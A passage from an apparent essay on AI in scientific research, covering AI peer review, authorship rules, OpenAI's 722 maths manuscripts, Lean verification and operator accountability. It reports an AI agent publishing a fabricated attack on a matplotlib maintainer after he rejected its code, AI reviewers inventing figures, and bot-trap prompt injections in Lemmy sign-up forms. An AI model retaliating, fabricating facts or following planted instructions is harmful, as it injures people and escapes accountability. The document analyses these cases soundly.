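Other results are less encouraging. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked several models to check four published papers, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had provided. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. The errors in Toda's test had already got past human referees, whereas an error inserted into a finished paper may contradict something elsewhere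 in the text, which gives a reviewer a clue. These studies are evidence against assuming that a paper is sound because an AI found nothing wrong with it, but not against Frank's rule, since an AI review costs little and comes on top of a human one.

In early results presented at the Peer Review Congress, AI reviews of submissions to BMJ journals scored 4.00 for constructiveness, compared with 3.00 for human reviews. These scores don't measure how many errors a review finds, and a constructive review can still miss a mistake in a paper's main calculation.

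Even if an AI finds more errors than the author does, the author still has to decide what each error means for the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer notices that the nitrate group sampled six wells after heavy rain. The group has to decide whether to exclude those wells, sample them again or explain why the rain doesn't matter. A model can offer an opinion on this too, possibly a good one. As models improve, it will be harder to argue that people must decide because they know best. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* gives a different reason, which is that scientists have to believe in an idea enough to pursue it and take responsibility for publishing the result.

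Frank's lab forbids using AI to review somebody else's paper unless the journal or conference allows it. At an editors' panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one speaker said that Wiley lets reviewers use AI to polish their own thoughts but not to read the manuscript or write the report. The paper argues that a reviewer who delegates the whole review replaces the expert judgment the journal wanted. Toda thinks bans on uploading manuscripts are hard to enforce and already outdated, and suggests that journals ask authors to post their papers publicly before submission. That would deal with confidentiality, but the journal would still not get the reviewer's own judgment.

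### Whether people must write and understand everything

One commenter on *Protecting cognitive integrity*, an AI policy that the GPAI Policy Lab posted for criticism, writes every word and line of code personally and uses AI only as a "smart book". Few labs would go that far with code. The Columbia policy makes the best case for writing first drafts without AI. Its author often discovers a gap in an idea only when writing out the mathematics. A student who writes the mathematics and then finds that the code does something else has caught a bug or a misunderstanding. A model that writes the mathematics from the code can't provide this check because it will describe whatever the code does. The policy also warns that an AI draft keeps its influence even after heavy editing.

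Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers should mostly disregard prose because anyone can now produce competent text, so its quality no longer separates good work from bad. This argument about what readers can infer from a text is compatible with the Columbia rule, which is about what writers learn by producing it.

In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's new limit on submissions and defends a much broader use of agents. Avasthi argues that research in which agents run analyses overnight is "still human science", because people choose the questions, judge the results and decide what to try next. Avasthi took the same approach to writing the post, which Frank's lab could not do for a paper. Avasthi gave Claude a set of grievances and ideas, had it organise them, then argued with it and revised the draft.

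Scientists have long depended on tools they can't fully explain, such as statistical software and commercial instruments, which supports Avasthi's account. But thousands of people have used and tested those tools, whereas an agent's new script may have had one user. Avasthi also assumes that people have time to judge. If agents finish 20 analyses overnight and a researcher spends an hour on them the next morning, each gets three minutes. The researcher may be choosing what looks interesting without judging whether any of it is true.

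A more fundamental objection to autonomous research is that it may not be science at all. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, reports that some experts doubt it is, since people have traditionally conceived, conducted and evaluated science. Avasthi's defence covers a researcher who chooses the question, decides whether to accept the answer and delegates the rest, but not a system that makes those decisions itself. For such a researcher, the practical dispute is about how much understanding the decisions require. The Columbia rule on follow-up questions addresses this more directly than Frank's ban on AI text, because a person can write every word of a paper without knowing what the code did. The ban is simpler to follow, though, and Frank presents it as a rule for the moment.

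### Trainees' skills

People usually learn to judge results by doing research work themselves, so handing all of that work to agents is risky. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, models lack practical knowledge that scientists build up over years of practice and failure, such as how to coax a line of cells into growing. Labs can now write some of this knowledge into "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a task. A trainee who has only used such a file may not notice when its instructions don't suit the cells they are growing.

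There is some evidence that AI help can impair learning. Schuck cites an Anthropic study in which developers who used AI while learning to code later did worse on learning and comprehension. The study is relevant because so much research now depends on code, but it doesn't show whether trainee scientists lose the ability to interpret an experiment, or whether the developers would have caught up with practice. In the Ai2 interviews, an early-career biologist described limiting AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students, and another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing.

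Ai2 concluded that the effect of automation depends on the person and the task. Automating a familiar procedure may save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it by hand. Schuck's lab makes a similar distinction and asks everyone to do the tasks that build core intellectual skills themselves. Trainees may hand over tasks they are already good at, which is sensible, or tasks they are less interested in learning, which is riskier because a student who finds statistics boring may be the one who most needs to practise it.

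Frank tells lab members who want to learn from a paper to read it before discussing it with a model, because the effort of reading helps them remember it. Others teach students to challenge AI output directly. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes University of Washington students testing AutoDiscovery, a tool that suggests possible findings for people to investigate. This is useful practice in judging output, but students also need to know the subject well enough to see what is wrong with a plausible result.

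A lab policy can't remove the pressure to work faster. Schuck's students worried about competing with people who use AI to produce one paper after another, and about funders who might see training as a needless expense. Schuck therefore wants neuroscientists to agree on a statement of norms for the whole field, as mathematicians did in their Leiden Declaration. In the meantime, a lab can at least make training useful to the project. A student on the nitrate study could write the main analysis by hand while an agent writes its own version separately, then work out why the two disagree. This would take longer than using the agent alone, but it would give the group an independent check on its result.

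## Authorship and responsibility for published work

Readers use the names on a paper to decide whom to credit and whom to ask when something looks wrong. An agent that ran the analysis and wrote the draft did much of what would qualify a person as an author, but the main publishing rules don't allow it to be listed as one. These rules fit reasonably well when a person has worked through the paper, but badly when an agent did nearly everything, as with most of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026.

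### Who counts as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have done all four of these things:

1. made a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. written the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content;
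3. approved the version for publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Raising funds doesn't make anyone an author, so ICMJE would put a head of department who only found the money for the nitrate study in the acknowledgements. A student who measured the wells meets the first criterion. The group must then give the student a chance to meet the second and third, so a professor can't keep the student off the paper by never showing them the draft.

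The group's agent analysed the readings and wrote the first draft, so it appears to meet the first two criteria. It can also produce a message approving the final version, though this probably does not count as approval. ICMJE excludes it under the fourth criterion because chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work", so people are responsible for whatever AI contributed. Authors also may not cite an AI as an author.

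Authors have to disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, they describe help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI use for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. The nitrate paper would need both statements.

In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI into a new section of its recommendations. The section has separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors, who have a role in ensuring that others use AI responsibly (ICMJE, 2026, annotated version). The same update added a rule that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study's results. If academics collaborate with a company, at least one academic should have had access to the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. The rule doesn't mention agents, but it's a good one for work done with them too, because a researcher who has read only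 an agent's summary of the data is in much the same position as an academic who has seen only what a sponsor chose to share.

Other publishers have taken the same position. Since January 2023, arXiv has held each author responsible for a paper's whole contents and barred AI tools from authorship. *Nature* announced in the same month that language models do not "currently" meet its authorship criteria, because they can't effectively be held accountable. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest in machine learning, required authors to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what they submitted.

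arXiv's rule is the most demanding if taken literally, since few authors can check every line of a joint paper. ICMJE more realistically expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part and to have confidence in those colleagues' integrity.

### The argument against AI authors

The case that ICMJE and *Nature* make takes only a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has three premises:

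1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. Being accountable requires the ability to answer questions about the work, correct it, and bear the consequences if it was wrong.
3. AI systems cannot do all of these.

If the premises are true, no AI system can be an author. But each of them is open to some doubt.

Authorship now combines credit with accountability, but journals could separate the two. Some have begun to by publishing a statement of what each person contributed, which ICMJE strongly encourages because readers can't tell from a name alone what the person did. A journal could list an agent as having analysed the data and name two people who answer for the result. The historical record would then be more accurate than if people were credited with an agent's ideas.

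A contribution statement can describe what an agent did without making it an author. Readers and databases treat the people named at the top of a paper as responsible for it. MEDLINE, the index of medical research, lists whichever names appear there as authors. If some of those names belonged to systems that couldn't answer for the work, readers would need a second list of those who could. Credit matters to people because it affects their jobs and funding, but it's unclear what an agent would do with it. The company that made the agent would probably benefit more, because every paper that listed the agent would advertise the company's product.

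The second premise is hard to apply because human authors often can't answer for everything in their paper. Some physics papers have thousands of authors, most of whom could not explain the detector electronics or the statistical model. ICMJE tells large groups that each member should be able to take public responsibility for the work and have full confidence in the rest of the group. In practice, an author asked about someone else's part has to find the right colleague, which an agent with its co-authors' email addresses could also do.

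Mathematicians face a similar limit. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result. The proof language Lean reduces the problem by checking contributions mechanically. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. If co-authors can rely on a stranger's proof because Lean has checked it, they can rely on an agent's proof for the same reason.

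These cases show that people can be accountable for a paper without personally knowing every detail, but not that accountability requires nothing of them. A physicist who can't explain the electronics still chose to join the collaboration, and stands to lose something if the group publishes nonsense. Journals also name authors who died before publication. They could have answered for the work when they did it, and their living co-authors have taken over that duty.

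Agents can already do much of what the third premise rules out. An agent can explain a line of code, or rerun an analysis with a correction, while its human colleagues are asleep. But its explanation may be unreliable. Unless it still has the context from the original work, it has to reconstruct its reasons from notes, and the AI Village's agents tended to keep their conclusions but lose their doubts. Human memory has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

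It is hard to make an agent face consequences for what it publishes. An operator can shut an agent down, but nobody has shown that this deters the agent or that it loses anything by it. A journal could ban the underlying model, but that would punish thousands of researchers who had used it properly. An agent also has no money to compensate anyone, so if the nitrate paper wrongly described the kit as safe for checking a baby's water, an affected family could get nothing from the agent.

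One reply is that sanctions exist to make authors careful, so a reliably careful system would not need them. That reliability would be a good reason to trust the system's work, but the family would still need someone to put things right. The premise would be much weaker if a future system had a lasting identity, a reputation it acted to protect, and assets of its own, and *Nature*'s word "currently" allows for that possibility.

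The argument works for present systems, but the concern behind it supports a weaker rule almost as well. Readers need somebody who can answer for a paper, but not everyone named on it has to be able to. A journal could allow an AI author as long as a person also signed for the whole paper, so the reasons for ICMJE's stricter rule are practical. The most important is that a human author who signs alongside an AI can blame the AI, and may therefore check less carefully.

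### A conference with AI first authors

James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues tried something close to the weaker rule at Agents4Science, an online conference they held in October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and the system was supposed to have led the work. People could be co-authors in a supporting role. AI reviewers assessed the submissions, and human experts then judged the best-rated ones. The conference accepted 48 of the roughly 250 papers it reviewed.

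The authors also filled in a checklist rating the hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing on a scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. The order of names was the same by rule on every paper, so readers had to look at the checklist to learn whether a person had chosen the hypothesis. Ordinary journals could ask for the same checklist without changing their definition of an author.

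Listing an AI as first author also did not remove the need for people. They chose to submit the papers, and they were the only listed authors who could suffer for a bad one. The conference was worth running as an experiment in what agents can produce. It is weak evidence about authorship, because all participants knew the unusual terms in advance and nobody was likely to treat an accepted paper as settled science.

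### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. There were two exceptions to the standard procedure. In one, a result about the Riemann zeta function, a person edited the write-up for readability.

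If nobody worked through the argument of such a paper, it has no eligible author under ICMJE's criteria. The person who typed the prompt may have chosen the problem, which could count as a contribution to the idea, but no human meets the second criterion, and the model can't meet the fourth. ICMJE's criteria are for medical journals, but mathematicians similarly expect authors to understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for the paper.

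OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, lists its author only as "OpenAI". ICMJE accepts group names, but only if the group also identifies the members who can take responsibility as authors. When only a company is named, a mathematician with a question about a particular page has no specific person to ask.

OpenAI asked for outside advice first. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the model's progress had surprised the company's mathematicians and started an internal discussion about how to tell the field. The company approached several outside mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members are unpaid. AGMAI says that it has no power over any company's decisions and that the company remains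 responsible for them.

AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) makes different recommendations for papers depending on whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it, the laboratory that produced it takes on a list of duties. In effect, such a paper has a responsible publisher but no author in the ordinary sense, which seems more honest than finding an employee to sign it.

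OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations, and it followed some more closely than others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, gives the figure for formal proofs.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas in each proof | Said it would improve citations in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
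| Give a summary of the reasoning behind each result | Published ten summaries |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Supplied some Lean code with around 45% of the papers |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number it attempted |
| Support work that helps people understand the results | Said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

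AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing private models on advanced problems altogether. OpenAI rejected this, arguing that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for the field.

### Three withdrawals in a day

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. Formalizing the proofs in Lean would very likely have exposed the error, because Lean rejects proofs with invalid steps.

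OpenAI had warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. The warning was fair, but it left the checking to whoever needed a result. About 400 of the papers came without Lean code. If a specialist needed a week for each, checking them all would take one person nearly eight years.

*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying which results depended on which. Including the three withdrawals, 17 papers, or about 2%, changed within three days. This figure is low, but it is only a minimum, since few of the papers can have had a careful reader by then.

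A spokesperson said that OpenAI corrects errors promptly, withdraws papers it can't repair, and regards this as the same iterative process that other manuscripts go through. The company has a good case on correction. It withdrew the papers within a day, attached an explanation to each and kept earlier versions public. Many journals take months or years to retract a paper.

It does less well on explanation. Mathematicians who make a major advance usually give seminars and answer colleagues' questions about it. If nobody at OpenAI understands a proof, the company can only pass questions to its model, which outsiders couldn't use themselves. The consequences were mostly damage to the company's reputation. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect the subject from AI called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The mathematician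 Terence Tao reposted the statement.

OpenAI had already accepted responsibility in principle. In August, after experts accused it of research misconduct over earlier results, a spokesperson said, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). That commitment is substantial but covers only correctness, and a correct paper can still be unfair to the people whose ideas it uses.

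Another company, the start-up Axiom, involves people more in producing its papers. Its system translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof. Human mathematicians then write an academic explanation of the proof, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes. This is slower than publishing 722 papers at once, but somebody has had to make sense of the proof in each paper.

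### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's guarantee that every step of a proof follows depends on Lean itself working correctly. In 2026, its developers fixed a bug in its core that could have made it accept a false proof. Such bugs are rare, and they are a much smaller worry than a tired referee missing an error.

Somebody also has to run the check, and an ordinary reader may not have a computer that can do it. Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and he or she declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

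A successful Lean check establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena counts 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI described the files as accompanying the papers and never claimed that they all proved the main theorems, but a reader who sees a Lean badge could easily assume so.

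Some mismatches between a theorem and its formal statement make the formal statement false. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

An error of that kind usually comes to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. For example, Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a catalogue with a missing or garbled entry would almost certainly be false.

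A statement that is too weak gives no such warning. If somebody accidentally limited Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof, even though Fermat could already prove that case in the seventeenth century.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object in four dimensions. It gave the proof, with a Lean version, to a committee of five outside physicists to check. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have found this problem, because the weaker theorem was true. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the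 proof passed them.

### Credit to earlier work

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof is equally valid whether its central idea came from the model, a 1985 paper or a colleague's unpublished notes, and citations appear only in the text around it.

Under AGMAI's rule, a company should search the literature for ideas related to those in a proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Mathematicians already credit one another for earlier work that played no part in their own discoveries. With a model, independence is also very hard to establish, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text and nobody can easily tell whether it rediscovered an idea or absorbed it in training. Citing the earlier paper is right in either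 case. It also helps readers, who may find a human explanation of the idea easier to follow than the model's.

An agent can do much of the searching. Deciding whether two arguments in different notation share an idea is harder, and AGMAI concedes that current models may not attribute ideas as well as mathematicians do. It still expects companies to do their best before publication, rather than leave all the attribution to mathematicians afterwards.

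OpenAI gave its largest results to groups of outside experts, which it called shepherds. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists their duties as understanding and verifying the proofs, writing explanations that people could follow, checking which earlier work the proofs cited, and deciding how to make the material public. This meant that people able to recognise problems in the proofs examined them, but it also left academics to do work that authors normally do before they show anyone a paper.

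The timing of publication soon caused trouble. The committee on Yang–Mills theory spent early November checking that the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas and colleagues explained at the time. While it did so, it withheld the Lean proof and a 1,147-page written version, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). Mathematicians objected to the secrecy.

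On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. They continued to think a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, and cited the missing credit as one reason. But they accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and wanted physicists to discuss the matter openly, preferably through a professional society.

A short delay would have helped with credit more than with correctness. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun Lean after publication and get the same answer. Credit is harder to fix, because the first version of a famous result gets most of the attention, and few readers check whose names a later version added.

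Lean also doesn't check whether a result matters. It would accept a proof that 1,000,003 is odd as readily as one of Fermat's Last Theorem. Referees and editors normally judge importance, and readers rely on that judgment when they decide what to read. When 722 papers arrived on the same day, somebody still had to choose among them. *OpenAI Math Collection* did part of this work for theoretical computer science and related subjects by sorting 188 of the papers into 103 families, so that specialists could find those relevant to them.

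## Tracing an agent's public act to a responsible person

Unlike a paper, an agent's email, blog post or code contribution may not name anyone responsible for it. A protocol can require such a message to state that an AI sent it, identify the operator, and give the recipient a way to complain and get a remedy, such as a correction or an end to further messages.

A message can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. If the nitrate group's agent writes to the hydrologist and says "I am an AI agent", the hydrologist knows it is an AI but not who runs it. If the message also names the university, the hydrologist may still have to search a staff directory for somebody who can stop the agent. A complaint can also succeed without revealing who owns the account, for instance if the mail provider suspends it but keeps the owner's identity private.

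A short notice could meet all three requirements:

> An AI agent wrote and sent this message for the well-water project at [university]. [Name] operates the agent and is responsible for what it does. If anything here is wrong or unwelcome, you can write to [address]. A person reads messages there every working day and can correct mistakes and stop the agent from contacting you.

The group should have its mail server add the notice, because an agent can lose the instruction to add it. Somebody also has to read the mailbox. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that's obvious. That duty doesn't include naming whoever runs the system.

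### The matplotlib case

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. One of them, the engineer Scott Shambaugh (2026), explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers had therefore required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the change.

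In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. The account's website identified it as an AI agent, and Shambaugh closed the request. The maintainers had also reserved the task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than it would have taken to write the code, because the task was meant to help a newcomer learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

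The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It then posted a link to the attack in the discussion of the closed request. A second post listed what the agent had learned, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

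About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. This second fabrication was much easier to deal with. As Shambaugh points out, the outlet admitted the error, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be unhappy with. Nobody could hold anyone responsible in this way for what MJ Rathbun did.

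Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The operator did so six days after the attack and has stayed anonymous. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, in a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

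The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, answer comments and schedule this work itself. The agent also had to blog often so the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator describes replying to the agent in five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its changes, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the negative reactions after the attack, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, but did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

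OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's version included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech, and not let humans or AI bully it when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, but "everything else is fair game". The agent could rewrite the file as long as it told the user.

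None of these lines is an order to attack, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no trick to defeat a model's safety training. But it also has no rule about naming people in public and doesn't require approval before the agent publishes. Only the agent's habit of reporting comments to its operator might have served as an approval step, and the operator had told it to stop asking.

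### Who wrote the attack

Outsiders cannot confirm the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent.

The best evidence for the first explanation is the account's activity on GitHub, which ran day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing about eight hours in. The two long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. This evidence makes the third explanation unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against the second, because a person needs only a few seconds to send an agent one sentence and had plenty of time to do so during the 59 hours. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but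 noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent into this while staying in full control of it.

Other evidence depends on the operator's honesty. The SOUL.md that the operator shared matches the one the agent posted, except for several missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the agent's blog and might have written both. The full logs would probably settle the matter, but outsiders have only the actions on GitHub.

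It is also unclear who wrote the instructions. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your" for "You're", while others read as if a model wrote them. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech entered the file. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote a few lines, the agent added more, and the operator then found the result too interesting to stop.

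Whether the operator ordered the attack or ignored the agent matters a good deal for deciding what the operator did wrong. An operator who ordered the attack meant to harm Shambaugh, while one who ignored the agent was careless. The law usually treats these differently, and crimes such as blackmail generally require intent. According to Shambaugh, the difference matters little to anyone else, because in both cases somebody now has an easy way to harass people, and this is true for the target.

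Operators can take away an agent's accounts or switch it off. After Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down, its activity on GitHub stopped. A comment from the agent's own account was therefore wrong to claim that an operator can only add a note to the prompt, while a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate. The comment used this supposed difference to argue that an operator can't really be responsible.

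### A model's name as a signature

According to the copy that Willison published, the AI Village's Christmas email to the programmer Rob Pike ended with a notice that the recipient was interacting with an AI system and that the project publishes all such conversations. The email also gave the Village's name and web address. But the sender's name and the signature were both "Claude Opus 4.5". Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

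The mistake is understandable because most people expect the name at the bottom of an email to be the sender's. The Village names its agents after their models, which suits viewers who follow the project to compare them, but a stranger has no reason to know this. "Claude Opus 4.5" is a product used by many unrelated people, so Pike couldn't tell from the name whom to complain to. A reply would have gone to the agent, which might never have read it.

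A model's name may not identify the agent. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on several companies' models, so no single model name would have been right all the time. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the first legal question after an AI causes harm will be which AI did it, and that this is unusually hard to answer. AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models.

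The Village's email would have been clearer if it had named "Sage's AI Village project" as the sender, given the name and address of one of the organisers, and mentioned the model further down.

### Disclosure in code contributions

Scientific Python, a community that supports scientific software projects, gives a good practical reason for contributors to name the model they used. A reviewer can then check the code with a model from a different family, which may notice different mistakes. The community's guide recommends full disclosure in most cases but leaves contributors some discretion when they have heavily edited the model's output.

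Contributors can record the model in a line beginning "Assisted-by" at the end of the note describing a code change, a convention borrowed from the Linux kernel. They should never let the model list itself as a co-author, because the code and the responsibility for it belong to the contributor. An AI also may not add a "Signed-off-by" line. In many projects, that line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and only a human can make that legal declaration.

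Under the guide, contributors should also write their own descriptions of a change and answer reviewers themselves. If an AI does reply for them, the reply should carry a label, because reviewers shouldn't have to talk to an AI without knowing it. One suggested set-up has the agent begin its text with a fixed line between two robot symbols.

Projects differ on whether and where contributors should disclose AI use. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, forbids mentioning AI in the record of a change and wants the disclosure in the description of the request. Some projects prefer not to know about AI use, so that nobody can single them out for it later. A contribution without a label may therefore be entirely human work, or it may be AI-assisted work sent to one of these projects.

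This system works on the assumption that a person directs the agent and submits the result. The label describes the tool, and the contributor's account leads to somebody who can explain the code. The account can be pseudonymous, as many in open-source software are, but a maintainer who gets sensible answers from its owner rarely needs a legal name.

MJ Rathbun had its own account and nobody answered for it, so Shambaugh would have learned little from the same label that he didn't already know from the agent's website. All three sample policies in the guide exclude fully autonomous agents, including the one that otherwise welcomes AI-assisted work. The guide also tells contributors not to use AI on tasks meant for newcomers. Either rule would have justified closing the request, but neither would have helped the maintainers find the operator.

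### Whether honesty pays

An agent that admits to being an AI may get worse treatment than one that hides it. Two self-described agents raised this problem in emails to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who published both in full in September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

The first came from an agent called Tenner, which described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. By its account, somebody had given it a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It said websites had repeatedly blocked it with puzzles meant to stop bots, bans on data-centre addresses and minimum account ages, but had never checked its identity. It complained that "there is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". It argued that sites encouraged bots to hide by refusing declared and undeclared bots with the same error message.

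Schneier published these claims without testing them. When a reader asked whether the senders were really autonomous or were people pretending, Schneier answered that they could be people, but that both emails read like an AI's writing. Tenner's email is also inconsistent about one of the sender's three rules. In the list at the start, the rule only forbids the sender to claim to be human if someone sincerely asks. Later, the email describes it as requiring the sender to declare itself in the first line of everything it posts, which is much stronger.

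Even if the facts are right, they don't quite support the conclusion. A site that refuses every connection from a data centre does so before reading the agent's declaration. By Tenner's own account, it refuses undeclared bots too, so an agent gains no advantage there by either declaring itself or hiding.

The incentive to hide is stronger where a person makes the decision. Shambaugh could apply matplotlib's rule quickly because MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he had been lucky in this and expected agents' writing to become harder to recognise. An agent that hid what it was might have had its code reviewed on its merits. The rule is still good because maintainers have limited time, but it rewards concealment as long as nobody finds out.

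In the second email to Schneier, the agent claimed to have read the sign-up forms of 257 communities on the social network Lemmy and found eight containing instructions meant for bots. One tells any bot to ignore the rest of the form and enter the answer to 24 + 24. A person would skip this instruction, so an answer of 48 reveals a careless agent. Such traps catch some agents that don't declare themselves, but only until models learn to recognise them.

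To give operators a reason to declare their agents, sites would have to offer declared agents something, such as a daily allowance of requests or a separate queue that maintainers check when they have time. Some of Schneier's readers suggested charging agents a tiny fee. That would cover the cost of the traffic, but a payment from an anonymous wallet wouldn't identify the operator. It would make more sense to give access in exchange for a verified operator identity and a working complaints address, which honest operators can easily provide and spammers would prefer to withhold.

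Neither email names a person. Tenner's rule against borrowing its operator's identity presumably prevents it from impersonating the operator, but it also leaves Schneier with no person to write to. Replies to the second email go to the agent. Both senders say they are AIs, so they meet the first requirement but not the second.

There are reasons to keep an operator's name private. Shambaugh found clues to the identity of MJ Rathbun's operator but didn't publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. A platform could hold the name and release it only when a court requires it, as long as it passes complaints on to the operator in the meantime. Few research groups need this protection, since they already sign their papers. A group that would be embarrassed to put its name on an email probably shouldn't have its agent send it.

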